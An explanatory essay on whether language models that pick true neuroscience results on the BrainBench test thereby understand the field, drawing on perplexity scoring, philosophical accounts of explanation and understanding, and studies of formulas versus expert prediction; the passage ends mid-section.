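# Does accurate prediction of experimental results amount to understanding a scientific field?

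## What have models predicted, and what could explain their success?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers have known since 2024 that some of these models can pick out the true result of an experiment more often than scientists in the same field who read the same description. This task is a form of outcome prediction, which means stating what an experiment will show from a description of its background and method, before seeing the result.

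People disagree about what success at this task shows. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call reliable prediction "a central test of our understanding" of the processes behind a result. But the team behind the best-known test expected human experts to keep supplying the explanations, and ended its discussion by calling prediction "very important, but not everything".

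That disagreement involves both whether a model that predicts a field's results understands the field and whether scientists who use the model come to understand more. The answers could differ. Even if the model understands the field, a laboratory could receive a correct forecast without reasons and be no wiser about why the result came out as it did.

### How a language model learns, and what perplexity measures

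Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads the tokens in order and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. Any knowledge the model gains about neurons comes from learning to predict the next token in texts about them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

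Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the model's average surprise. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the arithmetic: the surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Perplexity is the same average, converted back from logarithms into an ordinary number. For a text X of t tokens,

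PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means a less surprising text.

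The perplexity formula uses only tokens. Rewording a sentence changes its perplexity even if the meaning stays the same, and the formula does not separate surprising facts from surprising phrasing. This matters a good deal when researchers use perplexity to measure knowledge of the brain.

### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested prediction in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Their test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts (the summaries that open scientific papers) from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, ranging from molecular work to studies of behaviour. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and method but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The test-taker has to pick the original.

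A careless edit would reveal which abstract had been altered. If an editor changes "increases" to "decreases" in one sentence but the next sentence still refers to "this increase", an attentive reader can spot the fake without knowing any neuroscience. The team therefore told editors to change everything that could reveal the original, and to keep the altered abstract coherent, so that it was wrong about the brain but not illogical. The team also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write another 100 items under similar instructions, and the results were much the same, which is some evidence that the scores don't depend on the habits of one set of editors.

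The human experts clicked on the version they believed. For the models, the researchers entered each version separately, after a line of text casting the model as a neuroscientist, and calculated its perplexity. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. In an example from the article's diagram of the method, the original abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model is marked correct. Dividing 1 by each perplexity gives the typical probability per token, about 0.69 for the original and 0.46 for the altered version. The researchers used the gap between the perplexities, here 0.714, as a measure of the model's confidence.

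Real abstracts are harder to guess than that. The article plots Mistral-7B's perplexities for the correct abstracts on an axis marked at 5, 10 and 15. The two versions of each abstract are identical up to the first edit, so nearly all the difference in their perplexities comes from the altered words and how well the rest of the text fits with them. In the preprint of the article, Luo and colleagues tracked this difference token by token. Sometimes a model favoured the wrong version at the first edit but the right one by the end of the abstract.

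BrainBench tests a fairly undemanding kind of outcome prediction. The model chooses between two finished results, one of which is true, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model doesn't write its own forecast or give a reason for its choice.

### The scores

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%. The experts averaged 63.4%, and every one of the fifteen models beat that figure.

The researchers recruited 202 experts and excluded 31 for failing simple attention checks, never using the rating sliders or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty. They rated their own expertise on every abstract they judged. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when counting only the answers in the top fifth of those ratings.

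That last comparison is less severe than it sounds. According to the preprint, the top fifth of ratings began at around 50 on a 100-point scale, so many of these "most expert" answers came from people who claimed middling knowledge of the topic. Neuroscience is broad, and someone who studies memory in mice may know little about spinal cord repair. BrainBench compares models with competent neuroscientists outside their specialties, rather than with the few people who work on the exact question an abstract addresses.

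Correcting the scores for guessing shows how wide the gap is and how little reliable information it takes to match the experts. A test-taker who knew the answers to 27 of every 100 items and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 63%, the level of the experts. Scoring 81% this way would require knowing about 63 of every 100. This is a simplification, since nobody's knowledge really divides into certainty and coin-tossing.

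These models are now old. They belong to four families (Galactica, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) released between November 2022 and September 2023. The newest model in the side tests, Microsoft's Phi-3, dates from April 2024 and scored 82.5%. Size made little difference among models with about 7 billion weights or more. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the raw text predictors they came from. Further training on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 raised Mistral-7B's score from 83% to 86%.

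The models were right more often when they were more confident, as measured by the gap between the two perplexities. People were also right more often when they were more confident. But models and people found different items hard. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of items by difficulty and 0 means no relation, pairs of models agreed at 0.75 on average, while models and experts agreed at only 0.15. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since the experts gave 1,011 answers to 200 items, and about five answers per item is too few for a precise ranking. Still, the figures don't suggest that the models work the way neuroscientists do and are simply better at it.

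Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores. Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found no sign of memorisation. Abstracts from early 2023 were no easier than later ones, and a small model they trained only on papers from 2002 to 2022 still beat the experts.

Success depends heavily on the task. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of outcome prediction across the natural sciences, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. In November 2026, Tu and colleagues released laboratory ranking tasks, chosen partly for their difficulty and scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. The best AI agent to complete all 100 public tasks averaged 0.431. The highest average of any agent was 0.491, on the 44 tasks it completed.

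### Three explanations

A BrainBench item might describe an experiment in which researchers teach mice a maze, then switch off cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, while the mice sleep. In the original abstract, the mice remember the maze worse the next day, and in the altered abstract they remember it better. Why would a model give the original a lower perplexity?

**Literature patterns** are regularities across many papers that link methods, subjects and findings. Thousands of papers deal with the hippocampus, sleep or mazes. None is conclusive and some contradict each other, but switching off hippocampal cells goes with worse memory far more often than with better memory. A model trained on all of them has absorbed this tendency, though it needn't represent why the tendency exists. The BrainBench team leans towards this explanation. They suspect that prediction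 in neuroscience draws on "many noisy intertwined signals across subfields", and they expect that step-by-step reasoning would not help a model if this is true.

There is decent evidence that a model can score well by relying largely on such patterns. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, only on neuroscience papers. It had 124 million weights, a small fraction of the size of the models above, and scored 63%, level with the experts. It reached this score only after they rebuilt the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, so that more technical terms, such as the names of brain regions, stayed whole. A larger GPT-2 with 774 million weights reached 72%. A network this small, with only neuroscience to read, is unlikely to have developed much general reasoning ability. But 72% is still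 below the 81.4% of the much larger models above, and the small models learned from the papers as published, with all the habits of scientific writing left in. The experiment weakens the idea that expert-level scores require broad reasoning, but it can't show whether the models learned about the brain or only about the usual patterns in papers about it.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with every character in reverse order, and tested them on reversed abstracts. These models did as well as the ones trained on normal text. The researchers conclude that language models are general pattern learners and poor models of how people process language. The result is somewhat less surprising because the probability of a whole text can be calculated from either end, and BrainBench compares whole texts. Still, it shows that a model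 can choose correctly without reading from the method to the result, the order a scientist would follow when making a forecast.

Patterns in the literature can still be a good source of knowledge. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes human researchers as forming useful intuitions from patterns across prior work. It also reports that small models trained on past comparisons between ideas in AI research were more accurate than leading general-purpose models at forecasting which of two ideas would do better. If experts also rely on patterns in past work, the models may differ from them only in having learned more of these patterns.

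A **cue** is a feature of how a study is chosen, written or published that correlates with its result but isn't part of the phenomenon studied. One source of cues is publication bias, the tendency for positive or expected results to be published more often than others. Someone who knew about this bias but nothing about the hippocampus could bet that switching the cells off had an effect, in the direction most people would expect. The wording of an abstract can also contain cues. Authors write the abstract after they know the result, so they may have included an opening sentence about how sleep protects new memories because the finding supported it. BrainBench leaves that sentence unchanged. The rules for editors guard against altered abstracts that contradict themselves, but they don't address unaltered background that hints at the true result.

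Even fairly weak cues could matter. By the arithmetic above, a model using cues that settled 27 items in every 100 would match the experts without any knowledge of neuroscience. But the experts read the same abstracts, including the opening sentences, and have spent years reading similar ones. Cues can therefore explain the gap between models and people only if the models exploit them better. That is plausible for a system trained on far more abstracts than anyone could read, but it is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

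A **causal model** represents what depends on what, so one can use it to work out how the outcome would change if something were altered. For the mice, it might represent that the hippocampus replays the day's activity during sleep, that the replay strengthens connections in other parts of the brain, and that memory of the maze depends on those connections. One could then predict both the worse memory and the results of experiments that may not appear in any paper, such as silencing the cells only after the replay has finished.

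A causal model, unlike a record of correlations, distinguishes between intervening on a factor, which means deliberately changing it, and merely observing its value. Stressed mice, for example, might have both a quiet hippocampus and a poor memory. Observing the two together doesn't show whether the quiet hippocampus impairs memory, since stress could cause both. Switching off hippocampal cells in otherwise similar mice comes much closer to answering that question.

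Papers in fields like neuroscience report many interventions. A model trained on thousands of reports such as "we silenced this region and that behaviour declined" can predict the result of the next silencing experiment from the pattern alone. Correct predictions about interventions are therefore weak evidence of a causal model when the literature contains many similar interventions.

### Telling the explanations apart

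The three explanations can all be true at once. A model might get one item right from a cue and another from a pattern. For the mice in the maze, all three lead to the same answer, so a correct choice there is little evidence of which one applies. The explanations are also connected, since many patterns in the literature result from real causes, and a model that learns only from text would have to build any causal model from such patterns. Researchers can hope to find out how much of the accuracy each one explains.

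Researchers usually test these explanations by ablation, which means removing or scrambling part of a model's input, training or internals to see what its performance depends on. They can ablate the input by hiding a study's method, or by removing the sentences that motivate the study and hint at what it found. They can also leave the description whole and ask about conditions that the literature doesn't cover. Accuracy should change differently in these tests depending on which explanation is right.

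| Main source of accuracy | Method hidden | Authors' framing removed | Conditions beyond the literature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literature patterns | Large fall, because the patterns link methods to findings | Little change | Falls towards guessing as conditions move away from published work |
| Cues | Little change while the framing remains | Large fall | Holds if studies are still selected and written up in the usual way; fails on unselected results |
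| Causal model | Large fall, because there is no intervention to reason from | Little change | Holds for as long as the same causes operate |

The entries describe tendencies, so "little change" does not mean "none". A method section can contain cues about the result, since a laboratory that commits to a long and expensive procedure probably expects to find something. Background sentences can hold real information about the brain as well as hints about the result.

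Even so, the literature-pattern and causal-model explanations predict the same results for both ablations, so only the test with changed conditions can distinguish them. The cue explanation is easier to separate from the other two, provided that researchers remove the method and the framing one at a time. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with altered results, accuracy fell substantially. But this removed the method and the framing together, and all three explanations predict a fall in that case.

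## What would count as understanding a scientific field?

Ablations and changed conditions can show where a model's accuracy comes from, but not whether accuracy from that source amounts to understanding, because philosophers disagree about what understanding is. On one influential mid-twentieth-century view, good prediction and good explanation are almost the same thing. Few philosophers now accept this view in full, but the objections to it shaped most later accounts.

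### Prediction and explanation as the same argument

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and facts about the situation. Suppose someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands too, and by more than the glass. The facts about the thermometer and the water, together with the laws of heat and expansion, imply the drop and the rise. With C for facts, L for laws and E for the event, the general form is:

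C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ together imply E

Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation and a prediction are the same argument, deriving an event from facts and laws, and differ only in timing. The argument is an explanation if the event has already happened and someone supplies the facts and laws afterwards, and a prediction if someone has them first and derives the event before it happens. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

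The thesis concerns whole arguments, so it doesn't imply that a language model that predicts experimental results also explains them. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel agreed with critics that people usually call a single sentence a prediction, but replied that the thesis applies to the reasoning behind the sentence. BrainBench records only which of two abstracts has the lower perplexity. So even on the account that ties prediction most closely to explanation, a correct choice is only the conclusion of an explanation.

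A story from Galileo makes the gap vivid. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, quotes a character in one of Galileo's dialogues who had heard from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. The character adds that understanding why is worth far more than the gunners' word, or even repeated trials. In modern notation, and ignoring the air, the range is

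R = v² · sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed of the shot as it leaves the barrel, θ is the elevation and g is the strength of gravity. The sine is largest when 2θ is 90 degrees, so the best elevation is 45. The formula also implies something that Galileo thought nobody might ever have observed: shots equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50, land at the same distance.

In a version of BrainBench about cannons, experienced gunners could usually tell a true report of a firing trial from an altered one. By Hempel's standard, they still could not explain any of the results.

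### Where the symmetry breaks

Hempel later split the symmetry thesis into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel defended the claim about explanations against the philosopher Michael Scriven, whose example was paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor should predict that any given patient with syphilis won't develop it. If the patient does, the doctor explains it by the syphilis. Hempel answered in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that syphilis alone can't be the explanation. Otherwise a man's ticket would explain why he won the Irish sweepstakes, since only ticket holders can win.

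Whoever is right about paresis, the example is a reason not to infer too much from low scores. A neuroscientist who knows of two mechanisms with opposite effects may understand a good deal and still have to guess which will prevail in a particular experiment. The experts' score on BrainBench is therefore weak evidence about how well they understand the brain.

The claim that predictions can serve as explanations matters more here, and it is harder to defend. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, so holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Hempel discussed a similar example from medicine, Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the later symptoms, but the spots don't explain those symptoms.

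Hempel defended the claim, though he left the question open. He suggested that people hesitate to accept the spots as an explanation because they doubt that measles *always* follows them. A small local dose of the virus might produce the spots and nothing else, in which case the rule is not a law and cannot explain anything. But this defence implies that a rule can be almost perfectly reliable for prediction and still explain nothing. A model that learns from published papers can pick up many such rules.

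Another example, which Hempel credits to his colleague Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. If the top of the pole appears at an angle of 45 degrees from a point on the ground 80 feet away, geometry implies that the pole is 80 feet high. This is a sound deduction from general principles, but it doesn't explain why the pole has that height. Philosophers now usually use a shadow in the example. When the sun is at 45 degrees, an 80-foot pole casts an 80-foot shadow. One can calculate either length from the other, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length.

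People can change the shadow by changing the pole, but not the other way round, and this seems an obvious way to tell good deductions from bad. Hempel considered the same idea for the viewing angle and rejected it. He pointed out that if everything else stays fixed, people can change the angle only by changing the pole, so whenever the angle changes, the height changes too. He concluded that ordinary ideas about explanation offer no clear test for separating good deductions from bad.

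Hempel did accept that some sound predictions explain nothing. A statistician can use past records to forecast next month's traffic deaths in the United States, but nobody would say the records explain the deaths. In Hempel's view, this is because the forecast goes from one set of cases to another without any general law. A language model does something similar if it relies on literature patterns to predict a new result from thousands of old ones. But *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* adds that, on some theories of probability, such a forecast is sound only if the cases behave like draws from a random process with fixed chances, and that assumption is itself a statistical law.

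Bromberger approached the matter through language. According to Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, he noticed that one person can tell another the height of Kilimanjaro but can't *explain* it just by stating the number. By contrast, someone who wonders why a kettle hums before the water boils may rule out every cause they can think of and still be sure that there is one. Bromberger held that explanation relieves this sort of predicament, which can't arise when a question comes with a fixed list of answers. Every BrainBench item comes with two possible answers, so on this view even a perfect score contains no explanations, whether the test-taker is a professor or a machine.

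### Knowing what depends on what

James Woodward's account of explanation has been the most influential replacement for Hempel's. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) summarises Woodward's central idea as the claim that what people call "seeing" how things fit together is really an ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" For Woodward, these are questions about interventions.

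His definition of an intervention also deals with Hempel's doubt about the flagpole. To find out whether the shadow affects the pole, one has to change the shadow by some means other than changing the pole, such as shining a lamp on the shadow's tip. The shadow gets shorter, but the pole stays 80 feet high. Sawing off the top of the pole also shortens the shadow, but one can't learn from that whether the shadow affects the pole.

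Galileo's gunners come closer to understanding on this account than on Hempel's. They can say what would happen if they raised the barrel from 30 degrees to 40, so they understand something about range. But they can't say what would happen on the Moon. The range formula shows that 45 degrees would still be the best elevation, because g cancels out when elevations are compared. Every shot would go about six times as far, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of Earth's.

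A BrainBench item does include one question about what happens when something changes, such as when researchers switch off hippocampal cells while mice that have learned a maze sleep. But the test then moves on to another experiment in another area. It includes no questions about what would happen if the researchers silenced the cells an hour later, or silenced half of them, or used mice that had learned the maze weeks before. Woodward's account requires correct answers to many such questions about the same system, and two hundred correct choices about two hundred unrelated experiments provide only one answer for each.

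Finnur Dellsén's account also centres on dependence but doesn't tie understanding to explanation. For Dellsén, to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Knowing that something makes *no* difference counts too. Someone who knows that the best elevation doesn't depend on the speed of the shot understands cannons better, although this fact explains no particular shot. A system that never explained anything could in principle understand a field in this sense, which makes the account fairly favourable to language models. The account also makes it hard to check from the outside whether a system understands a field, since the system could choose correctly with a very incomplete model of what depends on what, or with none.

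### Understanding as something a person can do

Other philosophers base understanding on skills. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. His test of intelligibility is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure goes up.

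BrainBench tests only part of de Regt's standard. Many items depend on the direction of a result, which the model picks without any calculation about neurons. But de Regt's scientist reasons from a theory to its consequence, and a correct choice shows only that the model identified the consequence. One could test for both by giving a model an unfamiliar theory and asking what follows from it in a situation that nobody has written about.

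Alison Hills sets a more detailed standard for understanding why something is so. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and restate it in their own words. They can draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and give the right reasons when told the conclusion. They can also do both in similar but not identical cases. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, likewise stresses being able to apply what one has grasped, by anticipating how a change in one part of a system would alter the others.

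Predicting outcomes tests one of Hills's abilities, drawing the conclusion, and perhaps also the ability to do so in similar cases. It doesn't test the rest. A model that picks an outcome by perplexity and explains its pick afterwards may not have used any of the reasons it gives, even though they will usually be fluent. In a person, Hills's abilities belong together partly because the same grasp of the reasons is supposed to lie behind all of them, but somebody has to check whether that is true of a language model.

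Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is a matter of compression. On his account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. For example, a gunner might rely on a long table of elevations and ranges, but someone who knows Galileo's theory can generate the same table, and tables for guns that nobody has fired yet, from a line of algebra.

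Wilkenfeld's account fits language models unusually well, because their training pushes them towards compression. A token's surprisal in bits, as Greene defines it, is also the length of the shortest code a system could ideally use for that token, given the model's probabilities. A model with low perplexity on neuroscience abstracts can therefore encode them in few bits. But the model has compressed text about the brain, so a short description of how neuroscientists write would save bits, just as a short description of how neurons behave would.

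### Does accuracy imply understanding?

Nearly all these accounts require more than correct answers, and a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981 seems to show that correct answers can't guarantee the rest. Programmers list every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, and a machine answers each remark by looking up a suitable reply in the list. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, yet the programmers did all the thinking in its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

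BrainBench has 200 items with two choices each, so a complete answer key takes only 200 bits, or 25 bytes. A program that stored this key would score 100%, but nobody would say it knows what a neuron is.

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements, while EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt². Because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the measurements, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the test and EQUATION on 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score must say that LOOK-UP understands falling better, whereas someone who treats the score only as evidence of understanding can say that EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time.

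The natural reply is that real language models had no answer key. LOOK-UP gives no answer for 1.5 seconds if its table holds only whole seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. And no table could cover all the abstracts that neuroscientists might write. If a model has a perplexity of 5, there are in effect five options per token, so an abstract of 300 tokens could be written in 5³⁰⁰ ways, or about 10²¹⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system that keeps succeeding on new abstracts must be using some regularity that connects them with old ones.

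This reply works against the crude lookup table. Block's machine shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding, but the machine would need more atoms than exist, so it is a poor explanation of how an actual computer outscored the experts. Since Luo and colleagues also found that memorisation was unlikely for BrainBench, it is reasonable to conclude that the models have learned some real structure.

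Predicting new cases can take little structure. Suppose LOOK-UP gets one extra instruction, which is to take a value between the two nearest entries when a time isn't in the table. It now does quite well on new cases that fall between old ones, but it still contains no law of falling bodies. A language model could succeed in a similar way by treating each new experiment as a blend of the most similar published ones. That requires more than a lookup table but much less than a causal model. Such a system could pass a test based on new abstracts from the same journal about the same sorts of experiment.

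It also matters what the structure describes. A model trained on a century of newspaper horoscopes might well be able to tell a genuine horoscope for Leo from a copy with one prediction reversed, even for a column it had never seen, because astrologers have habits that a good learner would find. Its success on unseen cases would prove that it had learned something real about horoscopes, without proving anything about the influence of the planets.

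Many of the regularities in neuroscience papers, unlike those in horoscopes, come from real causes in the brain. So a model that has learned the structure of this literature has probably learned something about the brain. The lookup-table debate can't determine how much, because either side could be right whether the model learned mostly about neurons or mostly about authors' habits.

### Two accounts made for machines

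*Machine understanding* (Chen and colleagues, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) sorts existing definitions of understanding into two families rather than defending one definition. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of what depends on what. Ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Scoring well on a benchmark can therefore be part of understanding on an ability-based account, but it is only indirect evidence of understanding on a model-based one.

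Each family of accounts has a standard difficulty. Having the right internal representation isn't enough for understanding if the person can't use it. Someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation although the person constantly misapplies it, and it would be odd to say that they understand the law. The difficulty for ability accounts is that any finite set of correct answers is compatible with many different abilities, some broad and some narrow. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers rarely care only about a benchmark. They take it as a sign of some more general ability, and look for that ability in cases unlike the training data.

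Either kind of account can add further conditions. One is that the system's knowledge must come, directly or indirectly, from the thing it supposedly understands. A language model has never recorded from a neuron, but the people who wrote its training data have, and philosophers disagree about whether that connection is enough. Another possible condition is subjective experience, which is a more plausible requirement for understanding grief than for understanding the hippocampus. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

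Their most practical advice is to specify which system is supposed to understand what. "Language models understand neuroscience" is vague on both counts. A much safer claim is that Mistral-7B, together with a rule for comparing perplexities, can usually distinguish real results from altered ones in abstracts from one journal. Each generalization beyond that needs its own evidence. The framework clarifies disagreements without resolving them, and they acknowledge that the two families may not be separable, because testing an ability properly requires deciding which features of a case matter, and that already requires a view about how the target works.

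Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that neural networks often understand the things they predict. Under his definition, a system that understands a property of a target must contain an adequate model of some aspect of that target, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target. The system must also be able to use the model to derive approximately correct claims about the property.

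To separate learning from memorising, Freeborn uses a measure of description length. For data D and a hypothesis H, a hypothesis achieves real compression only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of whatever still needs describing once one has the hypothesis, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. A memorising system gains nothing over the list. Freeborn adds a test of robustness: the system's prediction should stay roughly the same when someone changes only features that are irrelevant to the answer.

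Freeborn's clearest example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept back the other 5,100 or so. For a long time it was almost perfect on the training pairs and poor on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Freeborn also broke down the network's scores into regular waves and found them concentrated in a few frequencies, as we would expect if the scores depend on the sum of the two numbers and not on each pair separately. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the network learned the rule.

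Even so, the example shows that compression is hard to measure. A plain list of the 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. By Freeborn's dimensions, the network's two main layers hold nearly 400,000 weights, so the network is larger than the list even at one bit per weight. Any compression lies in how the weights work together, and Freeborn had to analyse the trained network to find it. Nobody can tell how much a language model with billions of weights compresses from its size alone.

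In another example, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe of the model's internal activity could recover the contents of individual squares with error rates as low as about 2%. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The model had evidently built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves.

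Freeborn's requirement that the system itself derive its answers is hard to apply when a person or another program processes the system's output. He also trained a network to assign a number to each point in space so that the points assigned zero form a ring-shaped surface. A separate program then extracts the surface and counts its holes. It is unclear whether the network or the researcher worked out that there is one hole, and Freeborn treats the extraction program as the investigator's tool in one footnote and as part of the system in the next. BrainBench raises the same problem because the researchers compared the perplexities. The reasonable course is to count the scoring rule as part of the system, because it was the same for every item and needed no judgment, but the claim is then about the model and the rule together.

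Freeborn thinks that networks often understand, but that they usually fall short of what scientists hope for. He describes the scientific ideal as an understanding that people can write down in symbols, that derives a phenomenon from something more basic, and that covers many phenomena with a few principles. Networks tend to learn a patchwork of local rules instead. Patchworks are easy to find by gradual adjustment, and once the predictions are good enough, training provides little pressure to simplify them. In the addition example, a penalty on large weights provided that pressure, and Freeborn reports that without the penalty the network keeps memorising indefinitely. He calls the general pattern "fractured understanding" and suspects that it is why the same system can do brilliantly on one problem and fail on a similar one.

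He counts patchwork knowledge as real understanding, including the kind people use to catch balls and play chess without deriving anything from first principles. Neuroscience has few principles as general as Newton's laws, and much of what a working neuroscientist knows probably consists of local rules about particular regions and methods. If a language model's grasp of neuroscience is fragmented, that may partly reflect the state of the field.

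The argument is harder to apply to BrainBench because in all of Freeborn's examples the researcher knows the true rule or structure and can compare the network with it. He leaves general language models aside because people tend to confuse two questions about them, whether a model understands language and whether it thereby understands the world that the language describes. Similarly, a model that predicts experimental outcomes might understand the neuroscience literature without understanding the brain. His robustness test is also harder to run where the science is unfinished. Everyone can agree that rewording an abstract shouldn't change the result of the experiment, but neuroscientists may not yet know whether it matters that the mice were male.

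The accounts differ in the evidence that would show understanding, and so in how much a record of correct choices is worth.

| Account | Evidence that would count | What correct choices alone provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hempel | A derivation of the result from general laws and the facts of the experiment | The conclusion without the premises |
| Woodward | Correct answers about many altered versions of the same experiment | One answer per experiment |
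| Dellsén | An accurate and broad model of what the result does and doesn't depend on | Indirect evidence, since a poor model may also choose correctly |
| De Regt | Consequences of a theory, seen without calculation in new situations | Consequences, with no sign of a theory behind them |
| Hills and Grimm | Explanations in one's own words, and correct use of the same reasons in similar cases | Some evidence of use, none of explaining |
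| Wilkenfeld | A short, accurate description that generates a lot of useful information | Evidence of compressed text, which may or may not reflect the brain |
| Model-based family, in Chen and colleagues | Internal representations that match the target and affect the system's behaviour | Indirect evidence |
| Ability-based family, in Chen and colleagues | Success across a wide range of cases, including ones unlike the training data | Direct evidence of one narrow ability |
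| Freeborn | An internal model that tracks the target, and predictions that survive irrelevant changes | Evidence against pure memorisation, if the cases are new |

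## How can a formula predict better than experts who know more?

Block's machine and LOOK-UP are imaginary, but simple formulas that nobody credits with understanding have matched or beaten experts at prediction for about a century. In what psychologists call **actuarial prediction**, a fixed formula or table turns the facts of a case into a forecast, much as an insurer uses a driver's age and record to set a price. The alternative is clinical prediction, in which an expert judges each case individually.

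*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts an early comparison, which concerned parole. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job, then gave each man one point for every favourable fact and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime after release. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. When they expected a man to stay out of trouble, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, against 86% for Burgess's sum. When they expected him to break parole, the figures were 30% and 51%, against 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the sum gave a forecast for everyone.

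Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, gathered about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all but one of them, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. One study, by Theodore Sarbin, shows how little extra information could help. Sarbin predicted the grades of new university students from two numbers, their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors had both numbers, several more test scores and an interview with each student. The formula's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, and the counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.35 and 0.69. (A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and outcomes rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

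In a 1956 article, Meehl wrote that clinicians have special powers, but that these are unlikely to show up in straightforward prediction.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and education, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By the team's main criterion, formulas did substantially better in 63 studies, clinicians did substantially better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly tied. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. In a later analysis of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), which Recht also summarises, 52% favoured formulas, 10% favoured clinicians and 38% favoured neither.

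Experts rarely beat formulas, even though they often know things that the formulas leave out. But formulas tie with experts nearly as often as they beat them, so these results are less one-sided than they are often made out to be.

### An expert against a copy of the expert

A formula can predict better than an expert without containing better knowledge. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found a case where the formula's only source was the expert it outperformed.

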